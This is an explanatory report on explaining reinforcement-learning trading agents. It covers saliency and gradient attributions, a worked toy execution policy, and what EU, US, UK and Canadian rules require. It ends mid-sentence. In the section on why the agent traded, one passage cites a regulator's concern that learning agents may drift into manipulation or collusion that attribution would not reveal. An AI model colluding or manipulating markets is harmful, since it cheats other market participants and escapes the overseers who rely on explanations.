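# Explaining the decisions of reinforcement-learning trading agents: saliency, gradient attribution and their limits as assurance

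## What a learned trading agent is and what it means to explain a trade

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and over many repetitions it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. A reinforcement-learning trading agent is a program trained this way to make financial decisions, such as how many shares to buy in the next half minute or how to divide a fund between assets. Most recent agents store what they have learned in a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose numerical weights are set during training. The network turns market data into an order but contains no record of a reason for it.

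A risk manager, client or supervisor who wants to know why an agent placed an order can use explanation methods first built for other neural networks, mostly classifiers. Many of these methods produce an attribution, a set of numbers meant to measure how much each input contributed to the model's output. A saliency map shows these numbers by shade or size. How much an attribution explains depends on what the agent computes and what the person asking wants to know.

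### An agent that must buy before a deadline

An investor who wants a large number of shares rarely sends one big order, because it would use up the shares on offer at the best price and push the price up. Buying in pieces avoids some of that cost but leaves the investor exposed to price moves in the meantime. Traders call this problem optimal execution. It affects about $1 trillion of daily turnover in global equities and futures, according to *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (de Witt and Pakkanen, 2026).

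In *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models*, Espana, Hafsi and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on a small version of the problem. The agent must buy 25 shares within 600 seconds and can act every 25 seconds. Each "share" stands for the average size of an event in the order book, the public list of offers to buy and sell. At each decision the agent receives five numbers, called the state: the time, the quantity still to buy, the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell, the volume on offer at that price, and the volume buyers are seeking at the best bid. The state excludes news and orders hidden from the public book, so no correct explanation of this agent can cite either as an input.

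The agent can buy nothing, half the volume on offer at the best price, or all of it. The reward for buying a quantity *q* at price *P* is *q*(*P*₀ − *P*), where *P*₀ is the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer at the start. If *P*₀ was 100.00 and the agent buys two shares at 100.01, the reward is 2 × (100.00 − 100.01) = −0.02. At the deadline the agent loses a further 1.0 for every share it has failed to buy. Prices in this market move in steps of 0.01, so missing one share lowers the reward as much as overpaying for it by 100 steps. The trained agent left its order unfinished in only 0.045% of test runs.

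The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. This agent's policy works through Q-values. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on. During training, the algorithm compares its current estimate with a target:

target = reward just received + 0.995 × estimated value of the best next action

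It then adjusts the network's weights to narrow the gap. The factor 0.995 makes later rewards count slightly less than immediate ones. After about 500,000 practice runs, the policy is to compute three Q-values, one per action, and take the action with the highest.

Over 20,000 test runs, the agent's average reward was −0.259, compared with −0.365 for a schedule that buys at an even pace. The choice of inputs made a large difference. An agent with only three inputs (time, quantity left and price) and no option to buy half the volume averaged −0.386, worse than the even schedule. Adding the volume on offer as an input raised the average to −0.325, and adding the bid volume raised it to −0.290. The option to buy half the volume raised it to the full agent's −0.259.

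Other trading problems fit the same scheme. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Halperin, Kolm and Ritter, 2025), a guide for investment practitioners, describes typical choices for three of them.

| Task | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio allocation | Current holdings, recent returns, economic indicators | Target share of the portfolio for each asset | Return adjusted for risk, after trading costs |
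| Market making (quoting prices to both buyers and sellers) | Inventory, order-book features, volatility | Buying and selling quotes, and their sizes | Spread earned, less penalties for inventory risk and for losses to better-informed traders |
| Option hedging | Price of the underlying asset, time to expiry | Amount of the asset to hold | Hedging cost, adjusted for risk, with a minus sign |

Some of these agents have no Q-values. Policy-gradient methods train the policy directly, and the network can output the portfolio or the order size itself. An attribution for an order size concerns the order, whereas one for a Q-value concerns a forecast of reward, which can change while the order stays the same. Suppose the Q-values for buying nothing, half and all are −0.30, −0.28 and −0.33, so the agent buys half. If a higher price lowers all three by 0.10, every Q-value has changed substantially,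 but the agent still buys half.

### Why the network gives no reasons

The network that Espana and colleagues used is tiny by current standards, with five layers of 30 units and about 4,000 weights. Printing every weight would explain very little, because each one affects the output only in combination with many others, and none corresponds to "hurry up" or "wait for a better price". Training supplied rewards but no reasons for them, so the network has no stored reasons that a user could retrieve.

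Researchers can train a policy that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a decision tree, or they can compute a post-hoc explanation after training a model that wasn't designed to be readable. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and finds many examples of both. Some researchers train a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the opaque one, and read that instead. The surrogate describes the original model only to the extent that it imitates it accurately.

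Attributions are post-hoc explanations that rank a model's inputs, which the weights alone do not do. Espana and colleagues measured how strongly each Q-value responded to small changes in each input, and averaged the results over many stored decisions. The quantity left to buy scored about 0.4 and the price about 0.34. Time scored 0.10 at most, and the two volumes scored less than 0.08. They took this to suggest that the agent "mainly reacts to immediate market conditions". That reading goes somewhat beyond the scores, since the top-ranked input is the agent's own unfinished order, not a market condition.

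Averages of this kind describe the policy as a whole but do not explain a particular trade. Time could matter little for most of the ten minutes and then dominate in the last 25 seconds, and an average over all decisions would hide that. It is also a mistake to treat an attribution for one trade as a description of how the agent generally behaves. Saulières also treats a sequence of actions as something to explain separately. For execution, the sequence is often the natural unit, because a client who pays for a large order may care more about how the whole purchase unfolded than about any one slice of it.

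### A toy policy with a known answer

With a real network, nobody knows in advance what the correct explanation is. A policy simple enough to write on one line avoids that difficulty, and the same one will serve to work through each attribution method. It has two inputs, both scaled from 0 to 1. Urgency, *u*, is 0 when there is plenty of time and 1 when the deadline has arrived. Cheapness, *g*, is 0 when the price is at the expensive end of its usual range and 1 when it is at the cheap end. The output *f* is the share of the remaining order to buy now:

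*f* = min(1, 0.8*u* + 0.4*g*)

The "min" caps the result at 1 because the agent cannot buy more shares than it has left to buy. At *u* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.5, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so an agent with 10,000 shares left to buy would order 6,000. At *u* = 1 and *g* = 1, the sum is 1.2, which the cap reduces to 1, so the agent buys all the remaining shares.

This policy is untrained, and a learned one would have more inputs and a much less regular shape. The form of this policy's output is realistic, though. The execution agent in *ABIDES-MARL* (2025), a simulated market for studying trade execution, also chooses a trading intensity between 0 and 1 at each step, which sets the size of its order.

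An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, and plausible if it convinces a person. People often confuse the two, but the toy policy's order for 6,000 shares shows the difference. "The agent bought because the price was attractive" is plausible, since a sensible trader might say it. But cheapness contributed only 0.2 of the 0.6, so this explanation leaves out two thirds of the order. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If a network has picked up a meaningless quirk of its training data, the faithful explanation of a trade will sound absurd, even though it is the one the risk manager most needs to hear.

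### Four meanings of "why did it trade?"

Someone who asks why the agent bought those 6,000 shares may want to know which inputs moved the output, which is the question attributions address. In the toy case, urgency contributes 0.4 and cheapness 0.2 when the comparison is a state in which both are zero. These contributions depend on the comparison state. Compared with a state that has the same urgency but zero cheapness, the order is larger by 0.2, all of it due to cheapness.

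The person may instead want to know what would have changed the action. A counterfactual explanation answers this, and it can differ sharply from an attribution. At *u* = 1 and *g* = 1, an attribution may well assign part of the order to the cheap price. Yet if cheapness fell from 1 to 0.5, the agent would still buy everything, because 0.8 + 0.2 is exactly 1. A client told that the price "drove" the trade could wrongly conclude that a somewhat worse price would have meant a smaller order. Saulières notes that counterfactual methods are under-represented in work on reinforcement learning.

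A developer who asks why an agent made a trade is often asking what goal training rewarded. Suppose the agent of Espana and colleagues buys at a poor price just before the deadline. Time might receive the highest attribution, but it matters because the researchers set a penalty of 1.0 for each missing share, which is in the reward function and not in the state. The developer can look up the penalty, but an outsider who sees only the orders cannot infer it, because infinitely many reward functions are consistent with any set of observed behaviour, as Halperin and colleagues explain. The question has no answer for the toy policy, which was not trained.

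Finally, a supervisor may ask whether the behaviour was acceptable. Answering that requires a standard from outside the model, such as the client's instructions, the firm's risk limits or the law on market conduct. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, cites academic literature suggesting that learning agents of this type may tend towards manipulation or collusion. Two agents that had drifted into collusion could each be responding only to recent prices, in which case an accurate attribution for either one would look ordinary.

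### How far learned agents trade in live markets

Machine learning is common in electronic trading, but surveys have found little reinforcement learning. In 2022 the AFM, the Dutch regulator, examined four major Dutch proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money. It reported in *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms* that between 80% and 100% of their algorithms for liquid products such as shares and futures relied on machine learning. Those models predicted prices. The AFM found none that had learned which action to take, though some firms expected to use such models soon. ESMA (2024), the EU's markets regulator, described self-updating methods such as reinforcement learning as cutting edge in some applications but "still rare in practice".

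ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) reports a more recent survey, from the third quarter of 2025, in which firms listed 836 uses of AI, including ten in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. The survey did not count reinforcement learning separately, so it doesn't show how many of these uses involved it. The trading figures probably understate the activity, because only eight respondents were Dutch and, according to the law firm Linklaters, firms were invited to describe only their three main uses. In February 2026 ESMA referred to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading.

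However, some identifiable products are in live use. Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) offers clients an execution service called Aiden. RBC Borealis' *About Aiden* describes it as using deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) to buy or sell a given quantity within a time window. This is the 25-share problem at commercial scale. A trade-press article, *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*, reports that Aiden is live for equities and that RBC plans to extend the technology to currencies and interest-rate products.

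Published research is mostly at an earlier stage. Halperin and colleagues caution that many studies of algorithmic trading are proofs of concept, in settings that do not fully capture delays, trading frictions and flawed data. Espana and colleagues' agent has traded only in a simulator that reproduces the order flow of France Télécom shares between 2010 and 2012.

The best-documented live system does a narrower job than any of these agents and places no orders. Nasdaq offers an order type that must wait briefly before it can trade, which protects patient investors from sudden price moves. In September 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) allowed Nasdaq to set the wait with a reinforcement-learning model. Every 30 seconds, the model either keeps each stock's waiting time or changes it by a quarter or half of a millisecond, normally within a range of 0.25 to 2.5 milliseconds.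 Nasdaq finished the rollout in the second quarter of 2024, and its chief executive, Adena Friedman, credited the new version with 20% more volume and a 20% improvement in the rate at which orders are filled (Basar, 2024, *Nasdaq Finalizes Rollout of AI Order Type*).

Nasdaq's application, which the SEC published in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2023), listed all 142 of the model's inputs and indicated how strongly changes in each one correlated with the model's decisions. These correlations are useful information about the policy as a whole, but they don't establish which inputs the model uses, because an input it doesn't use can still correlate with its decisions by moving together with one it does.

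## What regulators and clients are entitled to ask

Nasdaq disclosed its model's inputs because US exchanges must file rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment. A bank, broker or fund that trains an agent to trade has no such duty. Its supervisors can demand a lot of information about the agent, nearly all of it about tests, limits and records. As of December 2026, neither the EU's rules on algorithmic trading nor the US market access rule imposes a standing duty on firms to explain why a model placed a particular order.

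Laws that give people a right to an explanation of an individual decision mainly cover automated credit refusals and automated decisions based on personal data. They seldom apply to trading orders. Demands that a trading model be "explainable" come mostly from supervisory guidance, which does not bind firms but influences what examiners ask for.

### EU rules on algorithmic trading

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have effective risk controls and to tell its national regulator that it trades this way. The regulator can require a description of the firm's strategies, the limits on its systems, its main controls and its testing, and can ask for further information at any time. Firms that use high-frequency techniques must also keep a time-ordered record of every order they place, including cancelled ones. Under the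 companion regulation, MiFIR, a firm's transaction reports must identify the algorithm responsible for a trade, so a supervisor can trace the trade to an algorithm, but the report does not include the reason for the trade.

According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a firm counts as trading by algorithm even if a human approves every order, because the algorithm has already determined the price, timing or size. The rules don't cover an algorithm that only points out an opportunity to a trader, provided the execution is not algorithmic. The agent that Espana and colleagues trained to buy 25 shares chooses both timing and quantity, so the rules would cover it if it traded live.

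The detailed requirements are in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6. A firm must test each algorithm before using it and after any material change, to check that it does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly markets. The firm must monitor its trading in real time, look for signs of market manipulation, and be able to cancel all its open orders at once. Every year its risk-management function must write a validation report, which senior management approves. ESMA expects the self-assessment behind that report to state whether the firm complies with each article of RTS 6.

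RTS 6 also requires firms to block orders that breach preset limits on price, value or volume. ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which only warn. It issued guidance on these controls after a review prompted by a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. The crash began when a Citigroup trader in London entered an order to sell a $444 billion basket of shares instead of a $58 million one. The bank's controls stopped part of the order, but its algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. UK regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024 for failings in its trading controls. The algorithm was executing the order it had been given, so an accurate explanation of its trades would have revealed no fault in the algorithm.

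ESMA now expects firms to check both the whole order and the running total of the smaller orders it is split into. An agent with 10,000 shares to buy should not be able to buy 12,000 by sending many small orders that are each within the limit.

RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, and to stay in contact with colleagues who know the technical detail. In its briefing, ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms "should be explainable" and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. That goes well beyond the text of the rule, and the briefing is not binding. ESMA doesn't name a method or, in this passage, call for an account of each order. A compliance officer could plausibly meet the expectation with a description of the agent's inputs, reward and usual behaviour, plus enough evidence to show that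 the description is accurate.

The guidance on changes may be harder to satisfy for a learning agent. ESMA lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which firms should consider testing again. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Retraining can also make explanations out of date. An attribution computed for a network in March may not hold after the firm retrains it in June.

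Buying the agent from a vendor doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility. ESMA expects the contract to give the firm access to test records and the power to switch the algorithm off without the vendor's consent.

### The US market access rule

The closest US counterpart to Article 17 is Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers that have direct access to an exchange or give their clients access. The broker's controls must check each order against preset credit or capital limits before it reaches the exchange. They must also reject orders that appear to be duplicates or whose price or size looks wrong.

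With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control. It must keep a written description of them and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply. SEC examiners can ask to see all of this. The rule applies equally to orders from a neural network and orders from a person.

The first enforcement case shows that the SEC looks at whether a firm's controls can stop bad orders. On 1 August 2012, the order router at Knight Capital, a large US broker, sent more than 4 million orders into the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million. Old code that had come back into use on one server no longer registered when a customer's order was complete. Knight could explain afterwards why the router had kept buying and selling, but the SEC still fined it $12 million in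 2013 because its controls had failed to stop the orders.

### Model-risk guidance for banks

Banks also answer to banking supervisors, who worry about model risk, the chance of losing money by relying on a model that is wrong or misused. For fifteen years the main US text on model risk was the guidance letter SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

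Under SR 26-2, validating a model means assessing its design, comparing its outputs with what happened, and monitoring it in use. Where the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate, the Federal Reserve and other agencies suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank could therefore use attributions to help validate an execution agent, or compare the agent's costs with the cost of buying in equal amounts over time, though the guidance doesn't require either.

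It is debatable whether SR 26-2 covers a reinforcement-learning trading agent. The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI but include other AI models, and the footnote that sets out the exclusion does not define "agentic AI". The term usually means systems built on language models that plan and carry out tasks, which a small network with five inputs does not resemble. But that network does act without human approval, and reinforcement-learning researchers have called such programs agents for decades.

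The replacement also removed some of the few explicit US statements on explainability. In 2021 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the agencies, published a handbook for its examiners. It called for a judgement on whether a model's explainability was appropriate to its use, according to *Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues. The OCC withdrew the handbook in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance, and announced there that the agencies would ask banks for information about their use of AI. Such a request creates no new rules, as The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) notes, but it can precede them.

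In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) sets out its expectations of banks in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with internal models, and it covers their other models too. The PRA describes explainability as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, it treats a lack of explainability as one source of model complexity. Complexity raises the model's risk rating, which brings closer scrutiny. The PRA also expects banks to make a model's merits and limitations clear to its users. A trading desk that can't explain its agent would therefore face more validation work, but SS1/23 does not require it to give a reason for each trade.

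Canada's supervisor, OSFI, gives explainability a larger place. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027 and will apply to all federally regulated financial institutions. Until then an older version remains in place, which applies only to deposit-taking institutions, according to Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release*. OSFI added material on explainability after firms asked for more guidance. Under the new version:

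- the model's owner considers, before development, how much explanation the model will need and whether a black-box approach calls for other controls;
- developers work to explainability requirements that can vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy and its possible effect on customers;
- independent reviewers judge whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use;
- at deployment, the institution passes explanations on to the appropriate people.

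OSFI lets each institution decide how much explanation a model needs. A bank can approve a model with known weaknesses if it has compensating controls or can justify the choice. Under this approach, an agent that splits the bank's own orders into smaller ones within tight limits could need less explanation than one that manages clients' savings.

### The EU AI Act and its right to an explanation

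The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on systems that it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these by use. Point 5 covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those that detect fraud, and systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Point 5 does not cover trading. ESMA confirms that AI-based algorithmic trading is outside the high-risk category, and notes that the list is subject to annual review.

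The list matters for explanations because of Article 86. As reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. Three conditions apply:

- the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III;
- it has legal effects on the person, or affects them to a similar degree;
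- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

A trading agent fails the first condition. It would usually fail the others even if the Commission added trading to the list, because an order to buy shares is not a decision about a person. Under the Act, a bank may have to tell a customer why it refused a €2,000 loan but not have to tell a pension fund why its agent bought €200 million of shares for the fund.

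The Digital Omnibus on AI, the first formal set of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) postpones the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028, but leaves Annex III itself unchanged. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is in a different chapter, which still applies from 2 August 2026. But the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed, so the right probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The Commission has also published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

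Two other parts of the Act could apply to an investment firm but not to its trading agent. Article 50 requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, which could apply to a chatbot for investors. The amended Act also lets the Commission's AI Office order companies to explain their systems, but mainly where one company supplies both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. A network that a bank trained only to trade shares is not a general-purpose model.

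### Rights over automated decisions about people

Data-protection law gives some people a right to an explanation. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The main exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

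The EU's Court of Justice explained that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to learn which procedure and principles the company had actually applied to the customer's data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. A list of attributions does not necessarily provide this kind of counterfactual explanation, as the toy policy's capped order showed.

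These articles will rarely cover an execution agent. Its state contains prices, volumes and an unfinished order, none of which is ordinarily personal data, and many of its clients are companies or funds, which have no rights under the GDPR. The articles are more likely to cover an automated adviser that uses a questionnaire to assign someone a risk level and then invests that person's savings, because it processes personal data and could affect the person significantly. It remains uncertain whether choosing a portfolio meets the legal threshold, and firms can often rely on consent or on the contract. If they do, they must still allow the client to ask for human review and to contest the decision.

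The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept the rights to information, human intervention and challenge. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) includes similar protections in its non-binding principles on AI. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that, under these principles, firms should give people channels to enquire about, appeal and request reviews of AI-driven decisions that affect them.

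### What a client can ask for

The client of an execution agent has a legal right to evidence about the result. Under Article 27 of MiFID II, a firm must take all sufficient steps to get the best possible result for its clients, taking account of price, cost, speed and the likelihood of execution. If a client asks, the firm must be able to show that it followed its execution policy. It can do so with time-stamped orders, the market prices at those times and a comparison with a benchmark. An attribution that gives the price more weight than the time left to trade would not show that the client got a good price.

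Retail clients who receive advice can ask for more. Before advising a client or managing a portfolio, an EU firm must collect information about the client's knowledge, finances, objectives and tolerance for losses, and must recommend or buy only what suits the client. The firm must also give retail clients it advises a written statement of how the recommendation fits those circumstances. If it manages the portfolio and has promised periodic assessments, its regular reports must include an updated statement. Under EU rules, automation does not reduce the firm's responsibility for suitability.

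A suitability statement explains how an individual investment decision fits the client rather than what a network computed. Suppose an agent moves a cautious client's portfolio from 40% shares to 60%. "Recent returns had the highest attribution" may describe the network correctly without giving the client any reason to think 60% is suitable. To show suitability, the firm needs the client's stated limits and an estimate of how much a portfolio with 60% in shares could lose.

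In a May 2024 statement on AI in retail investment services, ESMA reminded firms to be open about the role AI plays in investment decisions. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies largely on general rules, including its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to help retail customers understand what they are buying. The FCA has also run experiments on how consumers read explanations of AI decisions. In the US, SEC staff advised automated advisers in 2017 to tell clients that an algorithm manages their accounts and to describe its assumptions and limitations. This guidance concerns how the service works in general, so a firm can follow much of it before the agent makes any trades.

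### Can post-hoc methods satisfy model-risk rules?

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, who work at or with the BIS but express their own views, examined whether existing explanation methods can meet the demands that supervisors place on models. Most of their examples come from lending and insurance. They reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US, and found that few mentioned explainability by name, though other requirements implied it. A board that must understand a model, or a validator who must judge whether it is conceptually sound, needs some account of how it works.

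Deep neural networks have trouble meeting these requirements, and post-hoc methods only partly solve the problem. The paper discusses SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanations, and lists five weaknesses. An explanation may misdescribe the model, change sharply after a small change in the input, or fail to hold for other data. There is no agreed way to check whether it is correct, and a misleading explanation can look convincing. Guidelines also apply the strictest requirements to the models rated riskiest, and a lack of explainability raises that rating, so explanations matter most for the models that are hardest to explain.

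The authors distinguish global explanations, which describe a model's overall behaviour, from local ones, which concern a single output. They think developers, validators and regulators mostly need global explanations, and customers local ones. In trading, these needs can be reversed. A client who pays for execution may care about average costs over a year, while a supervisor investigating a sudden price fall may need to know what one agent did in a single minute.

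The International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers could require tools such as Shapley values or LIME whenever they use a complex model, provided they recognise the tools' limits. In one of its examples, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues repeat, a customer is told that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium. As the toy policy showed, such a percentage depends on the state chosen for comparison, which the example leaves out. Where a firm must justify decisions to investors, clients or auditors, the Swiss supervisor FINMA examines both what drives the model and how it behaves under different conditions.

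Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors let a firm use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. In return, the firm would have to test the model's stability often, monitor its outputs, strengthen human oversight, install circuit breakers that halt it in extreme conditions, and be ready to stop using it quickly.

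This proposal suits trading better than lending in one respect, because firms can measure an execution agent's costs within minutes but may not discover a bad loan for years. Still, "clearly better" is a demanding test. Espana and colleagues' agent beat an even buying schedule, which is the right kind of comparison, but only in a simulator built on one company's shares. A supervisor would want to see the same advantage in other stocks and in stressed markets.

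The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, also emphasized testing in its 2021 guidance on AI. Under the guidance, firms should test algorithms away from live markets, in normal and stressed conditions, and keep monitoring them afterwards. IOSCO also recommended that regulators consider requiring firms to give clients meaningful information about AI that affects their outcomes.

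### The duties as questions

The table restates these duties as questions that a firm would have to answer using a tool or other evidence. An attribution could help answer those about how an agent works and how a system used someone's data. To answer most of the others, a firm needs records, test results or facts about the client.

| Who asks | Source of the duty | Question to answer | Must the firm explain an individual decision? |
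|---|---|---|---|
| EU market supervisor | MiFID II Article 17, RTS 6 | Which algorithm placed these orders, under what limits, and what tests has it passed since it last changed? | No |
| Compliance staff at an EU firm | RTS 6, with ESMA's non-binding briefing | How does the agent generally turn market data into orders? | No |
| SEC examiner | Rule 15c3-5 | Would the broker's controls have stopped a faulty order? | No |
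| Validator at a US or UK bank | SR 26-2 (optional); SS1/23 | Is the design sound, does the model perform as expected, and where does it fail? | No |
| Model reviewer in Canada, from May 2027 | Guideline E-23 | Is the agent explainable enough for this use? | Depends on the standard the institution sets |
| Client who placed an order | MiFID II Article 27 | Did the firm follow its execution policy for my order? | It must show how it handled the order, not the model's reasons |
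| Retail client receiving advice | MiFID II suitability rules | Why does this investment suit me? | Yes, in terms of the client's circumstances |
| Person subject to a significant automated decision | GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | How did the system use my data, and would different data have changed the result? | Yes, but trading orders rarely qualify |
| Person refused credit, in practice from December 2027 | AI Act Article 86 | What part did the AI system play, and what were the main elements of the decision? | Yes, but trading is not covered |

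## Gradients, gradient norms and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution is the input gradient, which gives, for each input, the rate at which a model's output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Software for training neural networks already computes similar rates for the weights, and it can compute the input gradient in one backward pass. This takes little enough computation that gradients can be recorded for every order an agent places.

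Much of the early work on explaining reinforcement-learning agents, which Saulières reviews, concerned video games, where the inputs are pixels and share the same units. A trading agent's inputs are prices, volumes, times and quantities, which have different units, so the gradients with respect to them are not directly comparable. The analyst has to make several choices to rank the inputs by their gradients, and each choice can change the ranking.

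### Computing the gradient

The analyst first chooses an output to explain. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) differentiated the action of an agent that runs industrial air compressors. Their gradients measure how much a small change in an input, such as tank pressure, changes the action. The same choice works for a trading agent whose network outputs an order size or a portfolio weight.

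This method is harder to apply to an agent that picks from a short list of actions, because a small change in the state usually leaves the chosen action unchanged, so the gradient of the choice is zero. If the network gives each action a probability, the analyst can differentiate that instead. If it gives Q-values, the most informative quantity to differentiate is the gap between two of them, such as the Q-value of buying half the volume on offer minus that of buying nothing. In the earlier example, a higher price lowered all three Q-values equally, so each Q-value has a large gradient with respect to price, but the gaps between them don't change.

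Some researchers differentiate a measure of performance instead. *Deep Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2020) does this for a network whose 400 inputs are the prices and returns of four market indices over the past 50 observations. The gradients of the training objective were always largest for the most recent observations. This is a reason to try a shorter history, as the paper suggests, but it concerns how well the portfolio performed rather than why the network chose it.

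The ranking also depends on the scale chosen for each input. The toy policy's order, min(1, 0.8*u* + 0.4*g*), is below the cap at *u* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.5, so its gradient there is (0.8, 0.4). With 10,000 shares remaining, raising urgency by 0.01 adds 80 shares to the order, and raising cheapness by 0.01 adds 40. If the purchase has a ten-minute window and the developer feeds in the minutes remaining instead of urgency, the gradient for time is −0.08 per minute, because one minute is a tenth of the urgency scale. Cheapness, whose gradient is still 0.4, now ranks first, although the policy places the same orders.

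Analysts usually deal with this by rescaling each input to a fixed interval, or by converting it to a z-score (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation). The two methods can still give different rankings.

To describe the policy as a whole, the analyst averages over many states. Gradients may be positive in some states and negative in others, so most researchers take absolute values first to prevent them from cancelling:

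score for input *j* = average over states of |∂output / ∂*sⱼ*|

If every combination of urgency and cheapness is equally likely, the toy policy reaches its cap in one sixteenth of states, and the scores are 0.75 for urgency and 0.375 for cheapness.

Chen, Pelger and Zhu (2019), in *Deep Learning in Asset Pricing*, computed this score for a network that sets portfolio weights for thousands of stocks. Many trading agents also output portfolio weights, though this network was not trained by reinforcement learning. For each of 46 company characteristics, they averaged the score over stocks and months, then rescaled the averages to add up to one. Short-term reversal (based on the past month's return), unexplained trading volume and momentum ranked highest. In a linear regression, the score reduces to the size of the slope coefficient, so it is familiar to finance researchers. *Deep Partial Least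 Squares for Empirical Asset Pricing* (2022) interprets gradients in the same way.

A single average score for each characteristic hides how its effect varies between companies. For example, Chen and colleagues found that the ratio of a company's book value to its market value affected the weights of small and large companies very differently. They also found that most of their 178 macroeconomic series had very similar scores, which they attribute to strong dependence among the series. If the portfolio responds to a general economic trend, every series that shares the trend will look important.

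A gradient norm combines several gradients into one number, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. For the toy policy at (0.5, 0.5), it is √(0.64 + 0.16), or about 0.89. An analyst can take the norm over all inputs or over a group, such as one indicator's values for 30 stocks or one stock's price over 50 time steps. A group can rank high just because it has many members: a hundred inputs with gradients of 0.1 each have a norm of 1, twice that of a single input with a gradient of 0.5.

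### Sensitivity, importance and safety

A gradient norm measures local sensitivity. If the inputs move a small distance *d* in total, the output changes by at most about *d* times the norm. At (0.5, 0.5), a move of 0.01 in the most sensitive direction changes the toy agent's order by about 89 shares out of 10,000. A risk manager who worries about small errors in a price feed could use that figure, but it holds only near (0.5, 0.5).

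At *u* = 1 and *g* = 1 the toy policy's gradient is (0, 0), because the cap keeps the order the same when either input changes slightly. If urgency and cheapness had both been zero, the agent would have bought nothing, so the zero gradient does not mean that these inputs were unimportant to the order. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates the same problem, called saturation, with a small network whose output is the sum of its two inputs, up to a cap.

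Gradients can also change abruptly when the agent's order barely changes. At *u* = 1 and *g* = 0.49, the toy agent orders 9,960 of its remaining 10,000 shares and the gradient is (0.8, 0.4). At *g* = 0.51, it orders all 10,000 and the gradient is (0, 0), which no longer attributes the order to either input.

Averaging over states makes the result less dependent on any one point, and a small average can then be informative. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, survey results that connect the average squared gradient with the share of the output's variance in which an input plays any part. For independent inputs that are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, that share is at most

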